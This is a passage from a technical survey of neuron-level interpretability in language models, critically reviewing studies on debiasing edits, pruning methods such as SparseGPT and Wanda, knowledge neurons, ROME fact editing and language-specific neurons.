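| StereoSet (higher is better) | 58.5 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| WinoGender gap (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Reading accuracy | 63.5 | 63.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 55.5 |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 51.9 | 52.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 54.2 |

The StereoSet score is higher when a model prefers sensible sentences to nonsense and favours stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally often. The WinoGender gap is the difference in how well a model predicts matching sentences about men and women. The unscreened ranking has the best StereoSet score in the table, but the model with that score can barely process text. The result was even more extreme for Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama. Editing the neurons with the largest activations cut its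 WinoGender gap from 1.16 to 0.13, but its accuracy on a science test fell from 73.2 to 22.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The screened edit is the best evidence here that some bias can be removed with almost no harm to the model, but its effect was small. The WinoGender gap fell by 15 per cent in Llama-7B and by 9 per cent in Vicuna-7B, and fine-tuning reduced it more in both. Much of the bias was either in neurons that the screening rejected or spread over neurons that could not be identified by ablating them one at a time.

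The edge studies also tried to remove bias. Chandna and colleagues replaced the values on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2 with values from altered prompts. For one form of the nationality prompt in GPT-2 Small, this reduced bias by 36 per cent, but it also reduced performance by 23 per cent on a grammar test and 20 per cent on a test of recognising names. They conclude that bias shares components with other language tasks. The results varied widely, though. In Llama-2, one edit reduced nationality bias by 35 per cent and changed scores on both language tests by about 0.01 per cent. In GPT-2 Large, the edit reduced bias by 71 per cent when the prompt included the words "As expected", but increased it by 9 per cent when they were left out.

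Prama and colleagues added the control that most of these studies lack, which is the same edit on an equal number of random edges. These are the changes in Llama-3 8B after they replaced the values on 1 per cent of its edges:

| Edges | Bias | Grammar test | Common-sense test | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for bias | −35.6 per cent | −20.7 per cent | −54.0 per cent | +101,349 |
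| Random | −9.9 per cent | −19.0 per cent | −50.4 per cent | +303,301 |

The top-ranked edges affected the bias measure over three times as much as random ones, which supports the claim that they have a particular role in it. In GPT-2 Small the difference was much smaller, 3.2 per cent against 1.6. But the edited models were no longer usable. A model that gave all 128,256 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256, so an increase of about 100,000 means the edited model could barely predict text.

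Prama and colleagues interpret the damage as a sign that bias is entangled with general language ability. But intervening on random edges did roughly as much damage, so most of it comes from the intervention itself, which breaks the model wherever they apply it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the edges behind the bias matter more for language than other edges do. Testing that would require a gentler edit that leaves the model working when applied to random edges, and a comparison of the loss of ability at the same reduction in bias.

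## Pruning a model by what its neurons do

Researchers prune models for two reasons. One is to make a model smaller or faster while changing its behaviour as little as possible. The other, for which the model's size hardly matters, is to change its behaviour by removing harmful neurons, as Fairness Pruning tried to do with bias.

Martra and colleagues removed at most 40 neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, too few to make it noticeably faster. The model has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, and each neuron has three vectors of 2,048 weights, so 40 neurons hold about 246,000 of its 1.2 billion weights, or 0.02 per cent. If computing time fell in proportion, a model that writes 50 tokens a second would save about four millionths of a second per token. The actual saving was zero, because they set the weights to zero without taking them out of the matrices, so the computer still does the multiplications. A useful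 gain in speed requires removing over a thousand times as many neurons.

### Compression without interpretation

The simplest way to compress a model is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, but it works poorly on large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) tested it on OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights. The model stayed accurate with up to 10 per cent of its weights deleted, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 30 per cent. The paper's own method deleted 50 to 60 per cent with a minor loss of accuracy and no retraining, in under four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

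SparseGPT handles one layer at a time. It records the layer's inputs on some sample text, then looks for weights it can delete while keeping the layer's output on that text close to the original. After each deletion it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. For the weights $w$ that feed one output, with the recorded inputs in a matrix $X$, the cost of deleting weight $m$ is

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

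The divisor grows when the other inputs can reproduce input $m$. If two inputs are always equal and have weights 1 and 2, SparseGPT can delete the first weight and raise the second to 3 without changing the output, so the deletion adds no error.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, dropped the adjustment step. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by

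$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

which is the size of the weight times the overall size of its input on 128 sample passages. Suppose an output has a weight of 0.2 on an input whose size is 50, and a weight of 1 on an input whose size is 2. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.2, but Wanda scores it 10 against 2 and deletes the other. The difference matters in large models because a few entries of the residual stream are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Wanda's score is the square root of SparseGPT's if the inputs are uncorrelated, so it misses the duplicate inputs in the previous example. In return it needs only one forward pass, and computing the scores can be 300 times faster.

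These are average accuracies on seven tasks, in per cent, after each method deleted half of the weights:

| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| Magnitude pruning | 46.9 | 62.7 | 60.9 |
| SparseGPT | 54.9 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| Wanda | 54.2 | 66.7 | 67.0 |

The largest models lost almost no accuracy, and the 7B model lost about five points. But scattered zeros don't make a model faster on ordinary hardware, which multiplies by them like any other number. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros if at least two in every four consecutive weights are zero. When Wanda pruned in that stricter pattern, accuracy fell to 48.5 per cent for LLaMA 7B and 62.8 per cent for LLaMA 65B.

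Both methods use sample text only to measure inputs, so neither requires an interpretation of what a neuron means. Wanda also doesn't choose between neurons, because it deletes the same share of the weights feeding each output, which leaves every neuron with half of its input weights.

Later methods refined the scoring. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients computed within a region of the network, and *Thanos* (2025) prunes block by block. Another approach removes whole neurons or layers and then repairs the damage with distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the original. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model compressed this way.

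### What reading neurons could add

A researcher who studies a model's neurons before compressing it might hope to find some that do nothing and some that duplicate others. According to *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) sorted neurons into groups that include dead neurons, which are never active on the sampled text. Deleting a dead neuron from a model with ReLU doesn't change the model's output on that text. In current gated models, activations are seldom exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small a neuron's activations must be for it to count as dead.

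Dalvi and colleagues (2020) mostly used "redundant neurons" to mean duplicates. If neurons A and B always have the same activation, an engineer can delete B and add its output vector to A's, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. Deleting B without this correction loses its contribution. SparseGPT already makes such corrections, because the neurons' activations are the inputs to the matrix of output vectors. Recording activations is therefore enough to prune both dead and duplicate neurons, and a description of what the neurons respond to adds nothing.

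Descriptions would help if neurons for different abilities were separate, because a developer could then decide which abilities to give up. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, reports a result of this kind for Llama-3.2, although the method doesn't read neurons at all. It ranks them by the spread of their input weights,

$$\text{score}_j = \big(\max w_{\text{gate}} + |\min w_{\text{gate}}|\big) + \big(\max w_{\text{up}} + |\min w_{\text{up}}|\big)$$

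and removes those with the lowest scores from every layer. Cutting 40 per cent of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B removes about 52,000 of them and a quarter of the model's weights. Martra did this to the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to the "instruct" version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | Base, intact | Base, pruned | Instruct, intact | Instruct, pruned |
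|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 31.1 | 26.9 | 45.6 | 26.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.6 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 10.4 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 14.6 |

Martra concludes from the base models that pruning by this score hurts factual knowledge but preserves or improves instruction-following. A 3B base model showed the same pattern after losing 10 per cent of its neurons. But the 1B model's improvement on IFEval was 26 more successes out of 541 prompts, from a model that failed nine times in ten. Pruning also made it much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 12 to 56. IFEval tests requirements that a program can verify, such as the length of an answer, and a damaged model may meet some of them by accident.

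The instruct model is the better test because it could follow instructions before pruning, which cut its score by 60 per cent. Martra suggests that the extra training stored its changes in neurons with a small spread of weights, which are the ones the method removes. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that pruning pushed both versions towards the lowest scores the tests allow. MMLU questions have four options, and both pruned models score within two points of the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

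Martra explains another surprising result in a similar way. On a test of truthfulness, the pruned 1B model's score rose from 37.7 to 43.0 per cent by a measure that spreads credit over all the true answers, but hardly changed by one that requires the single best answer. A model that has become less certain about everything can gain on the first measure without getting better at telling truth from falsehood.

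The choice of score mattered a great deal, even among scores that didn't involve interpreting the neurons. Martra removed 10 per cent of the 1B model's neurons according to each of four rankings in turn, all computed from the weights alone. Perplexity on a test of predicting the last word of a passage rose from 5.4 to 18 with the ranking described above, and to between 407 and 1,523 with the other three, one of which was an ordinary measure of weight size. Frantar and Alistarh had warned that removing whole structures is much harder than removing scattered weights, and Martra did no retraining to recover the lost performance.

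The savings were also smaller than one would expect from the number of deleted weights. Removing 40 per cent of the neurons cut the 1B model's energy use per token by 14 per cent but left its speed almost unchanged, at 50.8 tokens a second against 50.9 before. The pruned model took longer to finish its answers, probably because they were longer.

Martra left a comparison with Wanda to later work. There seems to be no published study that directly compares pruning guided by neuron descriptions with a method like Wanda, on the same model with the same share removed. Wanda is a strong competitor because it scores every weight in a single pass, while describing 131,072 neurons takes many calls to a language model, and someone must still decide which neurons are dispensable.

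### Removing neurons that copy answers

To remove harm, researchers delete neurons with high scores instead of low ones. Ali, Wolf and Titov applied this to in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might list "New York → 2" and "Lyon → 1" and end with "Florida →". The task is to count vowels, so the answer is 3, but small models often copy the 2 or the 1 from the examples.

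They collected vowel-counting prompts on which a model made this mistake. Using integrated gradients, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap in probability between the answers in the examples and the correct answer. They then tried deleting between 1 and 10 per cent of the neurons in each block and kept the setting that did best on other vowel-counting prompts. Finally, they tested the pruned model on 18 different tasks, such as giving antonyms or the capitals of countries, without choosing any neurons again. These are accuracies with one example in the prompt, in per cent, along with those for an equal number of random neurons:

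| Model | Task | Intact | Copying neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Antonyms | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| OPT-350M | Upper case | 24 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-2 Small | Antonyms | 6 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Small | Upper case | 24 | 53 | 34 |
| Bloom-560M | Antonyms | 57 | 61 | 57 |
| Bloom-560M | Upper case | 76 | 81 | 76 |

This is good evidence of transfer, because the neurons came from a task that has little in common with the tests. Random pruning shows that deleting just any neurons doesn't produce these gains, except perhaps part of the gain in GPT-2 Small on upper case. With four examples in the prompt, the intact models made fewer mistakes and pruning often helped less. OPT-350M, for example, went from 92 to 97 per cent on upper case.

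A pruned model might have lost the ability to repeat an answer when repeating is right. Results on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence are evidence against this, because the correct label has usually appeared in one of the prompt's examples. Ali, Wolf and Titov report that pruning also improved Llama-2 and Llama-3 on these tasks, with larger gains than two methods that leave the model unchanged, reweighting the examples and searching for better instructions. But all of these tests are short tasks with examples, so they don't measure what the pruned models lost when writing ordinary text.

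### Pruning influential neurons for one task

The same three researchers and a colleague took the idea further in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025). They hypothesised that some neurons make a model confident by exploiting accidental patterns in its training data, and that these neurons do harm on a new task. They took ten random questions from the new task and used integrated gradients to measure how much each neuron raised the score of the model's top answer, whether or not that answer was right. They then deleted the 5 to 40 per cent of neurons in one layer that raised it most, by setting their gate weights to zero, which silences them on every token.

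Here are the accuracies for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), sentiment (SST2) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). The table includes the best result on each test from five versions of steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs:

| Method | MMLU | SST2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 44.9 | 88.6 | 70.5 |
| Random neurons pruned | 44.1 | 88.7 | 70.5 |
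| High-scoring neurons pruned | 49.7 | 93.5 | 78.1 |
| Best steering result | 48.2 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning | not reported | 96.7 | 88.8 |

Pruning also improved three newer models on all six tests, and scoring the neurons took less than a minute per task. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-2-7B-Chat gained only 0.7 points from pruning, while fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 63 to 90 per cent. In several languages other than English, steering helped more than pruning.

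Ali, Katz and colleagues say that their method needs no annotated labels, but this is true only of the scoring step. They chose the layer and the share of neurons by measuring accuracy on the same ten questions, which requires the correct answers. For a model with 32 layers and eight possible shares, this means choosing among 256 combinations using only ten questions. The gains still appeared on separate test sets, and five different random sets of ten questions gave BoolQ accuracies within about a point of each other for Llama-3.1-8B. So the improvement is real, but the explanation for it remains doubtful.

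Choosing neurons from questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly gave 85.3 per cent on BoolQ, while choosing them from questions it answered wrongly gave 79.8. On SST2, the second method left the model slightly worse than before pruning. If the deleted neurons caused mistakes, the wrongly answered questions should have been the better place to find them. Another possible explanation for the gains from pruning is that the intact model answers "yes" too often, and deleting neurons that push towards "yes" makes it do so less. Counting the "yes" answers before and after pruning would test this.

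It is also hard to say which of the deleted neurons were harmful, because there were so many. For BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B did best with 35 per cent of a layer deleted, or about 5,000 neurons. Some may have been harmful and many others irrelevant. Ali, Katz and colleagues also made a separate pruned version for each task and did not report how much performance each version lost on the other tasks. Their method therefore takes little compute to adapt a model to one task, but the results don't show that the deleted neurons are bad for the model in general. The copying study gives stronger evidence of general harm, since pruning a single set of neurons helped on many tasks.

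### Few neurons per token, most neurons overall

Both harm-removal studies deleted neurons permanently, and so did Martra. Tigges and colleagues instead ablated whichever activations were weakest on each token. A model can need far fewer neurons on any one token than it needs overall. For example, a model might have five neurons, one active on every token and the other four responding to places, music, money and dates. Each token needs at most two neurons, or 40 per cent. But a text that mentions all four subjects needs all five, and deleting any of them would harm the model's performance on some text.

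The set of neurons a model needs grows quickly as it processes more tokens. If each token needed a random 21.5 per cent of the neurons, the share not needed by any of the first 20 tokens would be 0.785 to the power of 20, or less than 1 per cent. In practice it takes far more than 20 tokens to reach that point, because tokens on related subjects use many of the same neurons, but a general-purpose model has to deal with every subject.

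The figure of 21.5 per cent comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous forum post from late November. Its authors measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the rise that Tigges and colleagues reported. They kept the most strongly activated neurons, set the others to zero, and did this for 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. In the four families of ordinary models, those without a mixture of experts, the share needed fell as models grew and the number needed rose:

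| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share still rose. Which trend matters depends on the purpose. The share is a rough guide to how much computation a machine could skip on each token. The number is closer to what a person would have to read to explain one prediction, and by that standard the larger models are harder to understand.

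The method probably exaggerates the rise in the count. Larger models start with a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9 per cent lets their loss rise by less. A loss of 3 may rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 by only 0.058. Allowing every model the same absolute increase would show how much of the rise in the count remains. The work is also a forum post by unnamed authors, so it needs replication more than most.

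inneratom-ai also reexamined the mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues used. They had kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the experts chosen for each token, and left untouched a shared expert that runs on every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the active neurons together brought the share needed down to 12 per cent.

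To gain speed from this sparsity, a system would have to identify the weak neurons before computing them. A mixture of experts does a coarse version of this when its router, a small extra component, picks the neurons for each token. All of its neurons must stay in the model, because other tokens use them.

### When sparse and readable come apart

Researchers also hope that a model with fewer active parts will be easier to interpret, and two studies that built sparsity into training support this. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the model keeps only its most active neurons on each token. GPT-4o mini described 100 of these neurons, then used each description to tell ten passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7 per cent for neurons from an ordinary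 model with equally wide layers. Guessing would score 50 per cent. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied small models in which training had forced most weights to zero. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights had a clear individual explanation, compared with almost none in ordinary models.

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, found a case where the two diverged. They trained models with about three million weights on simple children's stories. Each model processed every text twice, once normally and once with only a few units left on in each layer. Training reduced the sum of the two errors. Afterwards they removed the restriction, which left an ordinary transformer.

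By several measures, the resulting models were easier to interpret. The average score of automated neuron descriptions, computed with OpenAI's 2023 method, rose from 0.41 to 0.46. The circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence shrank from 79 connections to 30 in the best versions. Yet the models became less sparse by the measure Ferrao and colleagues use, the L1 norm, which rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. They also predicted text less well, with perplexity rising from 5.7 to between 6.5 and 7.0.

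How much this finding means depends on what the L1 norm measures. The paper defines it once as the size of the activations and once as a normalised sum of the weights. Under either definition, the norm can grow without any change in the number of zeros, as it would if every value doubled. The models were less sparse by this measure, but neurons in their later layers also responded to fewer types of token than before, which suggests more sparsity of a different kind. This selectivity makes a neuron easier to describe. Counting how many neurons each model needs per token, as inneratom-ai did, would be a more direct way to compare the models.

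## Locating facts, languages and subject areas

Pruning only requires finding neurons that a model can do without. Correcting one fact or deleting one subject requires finding neurons that matter a great deal for that item and little for anything else. Researchers have reported such neurons for single facts, for French and for school biology, usually in the form "the model keeps X here". That sentence can mean at least four things:

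- The neurons are more active on text about X than on other text.
- The model gets worse at X without them.
- The model gets worse at X without them and stays about as good at everything else.
- Changing them changes X wherever the model uses it, including in tasks that don't mention X.

Suppose a researcher uses a multiple-choice biology quiz to find 500 "biology" neurons, ablates them and measures accuracy on three tests. The researcher then does the same with 500 random neurons from the same layers, and with 500 neurons that matter for any kind of text. These results are invented and in per cent:

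| Neurons ablated | Biology quiz | Quiz on other subjects | Medical cases that need biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| 500 "biology" neurons | 50 | 66 | 65 |
| 500 random neurons | 78 | 74 | 69 |
| 500 neurons important for any text | 61 | 57 | 52 |

One way to compute selectivity is to subtract the fall on other subjects from the fall on biology. For the "biology" neurons this gives

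$$(80 - 50) - (75 - 66) = 30 - 9 = 21 \text{ points}$$

The random neurons score 1 point (2 − 1), and so do the generally important ones (19 − 18). The biology column alone would suggest that the generally important neurons held biology too. Some studies divide the two falls instead of subtracting them, which gives 3.3 for the "biology" neurons and 2 for the random ones. The ratio for the random neurons is less meaningful than it looks, because it depends on a difference of a single point.

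The last column shows whether the effect of deleting the "biology" neurons carries over to another task. Without them, the model loses 30 points on the quiz but only 5 on medical cases. The neurons matter for the quiz, but the model still has most of the biology it needs for the medical cases.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in a version of BERT with 36,864 neurons. BERT fills in missing words, so they tested facts with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", where the answer is "Dublin". They used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. For each prompt, they scored every neuron with integrated gradients, moving that neuron's activation from zero to its normal value. Because nothing else changes, the score is an estimate, made from 20 gradients, of how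 much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if that neuron were set to zero.

A neuron that supports grammar or a common word could also score highly on one prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron on each prompt, then only those shared by most of the prompts for the fact. They first required a neuron to appear in 70 per cent of the prompts, then adjusted this figure for each relation (such as "capital of") until its facts had between two and five neurons on average. The overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact is not evidence that a fact occupies about four neurons, because they had chosen the range in advance.

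Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and pairs with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing or doubling a similar number of highly active neurons lowered it by 1 to 2 per cent. The method chose the fact's neurons for having this effect, which weakens the comparison. The 29 per cent fall is also modest, since it would take a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which would usually leave the correct answer as the model's first choice.

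Dai and colleagues got better evidence by testing on new text. They collected sentences from a search engine and measured the average activation of each fact's neurons. It was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both things the fact connects, 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first, and −0.018 on random sentences. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" but −0.30 on one about enjoying Dublin as a visitor.

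"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also reports an attempt to change facts by editing neurons. The edit subtracted the vector for the old answer from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction for 34.4 per cent of facts, and for none when random neurons were edited. But random neurons are a poor control, because they may be nearly inactive on the prompt, and rewriting the output vector of such a neuron has almost no effect. A comparison with equally active neurons would have shown whether the location mattered.

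Finally, they tried to erase four whole relations that often involve personal information, by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons per relation to zero. Perplexity on places of birth rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1 per cent. That is very selective, but the model had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase, since a perplexity of 1,450 means that it typically gave the right one a probability of about 1 in 1,450. On citizenship, which the model predicted best of the four, perplexity rose only from 28 to 38.

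### Whether a fact's location helps with editing it

If a model stores a fact in a particular place, editing the model there should be the best way to change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already recalled correctly. The study looked at whole MLP layers, not single neurons.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues (2022). The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, which makes the model much less likely to give the correct answer. In one example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers at one token and measures how much the probability recovers. If it rises to 0.65, the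 tracing effect is (0.65 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.70.

Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one, separately at each of nine layers, using an editing method called ROME that makes a small change to one layer's matrix of output vectors. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

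Part of the reason may be that ROME achieved over 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used three other editing methods. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, leaving much unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

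Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. A fact might then be stored at layer 16 and still be easy to change at layer 6. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited part stored the fact, and this also applies to the neurons that Dai and colleagues rewrote. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a different question from where to intervene.

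### Knowledge or word patterns

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the search by Dai and colleagues to grammar instead of facts. They used pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses" and looked for the neurons in BERT that raised the probability of the correct word. The search found one neuron for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of the pairs with "that", and another for every pair with "these" or "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the search picked them out about as sharply.

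Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that had not been used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The edits also seldom changed which word BERT preferred. In one test, BERT chose the correct word in every pair before the edit and in 94.8 per cent of pairs afterwards. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

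ROME is far more reliable, producing the new answer in at least 96 per cent of cases, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits don't extend to closely related statements. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Yao and colleagues found that edits carried over to reworded questions about 90 per cent of the time, but to questions whose answers depend on the edited fact only about 50 per cent. For instance, a model edited to place someone's degree at Harvard instead of Trinity College should also place the person's student days in Boston instead of Dublin.

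Niu and colleagues argue from these failures that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two separate associations. Editing the neurons that hold the first would then leave the second unchanged. Niu and colleagues require knowledge to work in both directions, so they would not count either association alone as knowledge of the fact. On either view, a developer can't correct the fact by changing only the neurons behind one phrasing.

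The evidence from grammar also gives the method some support, since a search on four words found a neuron with a consistent effect on many other words. More recent work uses the same idea with stricter tests. Large claims about storage are rarer, and measurements of side effects are more common. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that handle images and scores each method on both suppressing the target knowledge and preserving the rest. The method that disturbed other knowledge least also suppressed the target less, as expected if its neurons have little influence on anything.

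The best recent evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who changed the state capital that Llama 3.1 8B output by steering neurons for an intermediate step, the state that a city is in. This is closer to changing a fact wherever the model uses it than any result from fill-in-the-blank prompts. However, the steering changes which state is represented on one prompt and does not permanently change the information the model stores about that state.

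### Neurons for particular languages

Language is an easier target than a fact, because researchers can collect unlimited text that is certain to be in French. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages. They counted a gated neuron as active when its gate value was above zero after the SiLU function, and recorded the share $p_{j,k}$ of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $j$ was active. They then scaled each neuron's shares to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

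$$\text{entropy}_j = -\sum_k p'_{j,k} \ln p'_{j,k}, \qquad p'_{j,k} = \frac{p_{j,k}}{\sum_m p_{j,m}}$$

A neuron's entropy is low when it is active mostly on one language. A neuron active on 60 per cent of French tokens and 3 per cent each of English and Chinese tokens has an entropy of 0.37, while one equally active on all three languages has the maximum, 1.10. Tang and colleagues took the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy and dropped those that were seldom active in any language. In the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, this left about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons.

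They then set the neurons for one language at a time to zero and had the model answer general questions translated into six languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10:

| Language of the questions | No neurons off | Random neurons off | Chinese neurons off | French neurons off | Spanish neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.51 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 2.57 |
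| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 |

Without the Chinese neurons, the grade for Chinese fell by 1.84 and the other grades by 0.48 on average, a selectivity of 1.36 points. Selectivity was 1.05 for the French neurons but only 0.68 for the Spanish neurons, because removing the Spanish neurons lowered the grade for French by 1.62 and the grade for Spanish by 1.50. Removing random neurons made little difference. The researchers chose the neurons using encyclopaedia articles and tested them on answers to questions, so the results also show transfer across kinds of text.

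The model seems to lose the ability to write the language more than the knowledge it expresses in it. When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons gave a relevant answer, but in a mixture of Traditional characters and English. Most of the neurons are in the first few and last few layers, which fits this explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert every language into a shared representation close to English, and the late layers convert the result back into words.

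If the model uses its English neurons for all languages, that may explain why the search found only 836 neurons for English, compared with 4,980 to 6,154 for each of the other languages. Those neurons would be active on all text and have high entropy, so a method that selects neurons active in only one language would miss them, however much English depends on them.

Languages other than French and Spanish also share neurons. In SeaLLMs3 7B, a model for South-East Asian languages, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay, and some between Chinese and Japanese, which have characters in common. Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili also shared neurons, although they have little in common except that the model saw little text in any of them, so some "Swahili" neurons may respond to unfamiliar text rather than to Swahili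 itself.

The method works less well on programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the entropy score to English and eleven programming languages. For some languages, switching off the neurons the score picked out did not hurt that language more than the others. In CodeLlama 7B, only English had neurons with a clearly larger effect on their own language. Programming languages share much of their structure and many keywords, so a model gains less from representing them separately. The title of *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) suggests that finding a language's neurons may also do little to help a model with weaker languages.

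### Units for language in general

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read strings of invented words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, each twelve words long. The units they examined were entries of the residual stream at the end of each block, not neurons in an MLP layer. They ranked the units by how reliably each one activated more strongly on the sentences than on the invented words.

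They removed the top units from ten of the models and tested the models on grammar and language understanding. Removing 0.125 per cent of the units, or about 160 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1 per cent removed, Llama 3.1 8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With 1 per cent of random units removed, it finished the sentence correctly.

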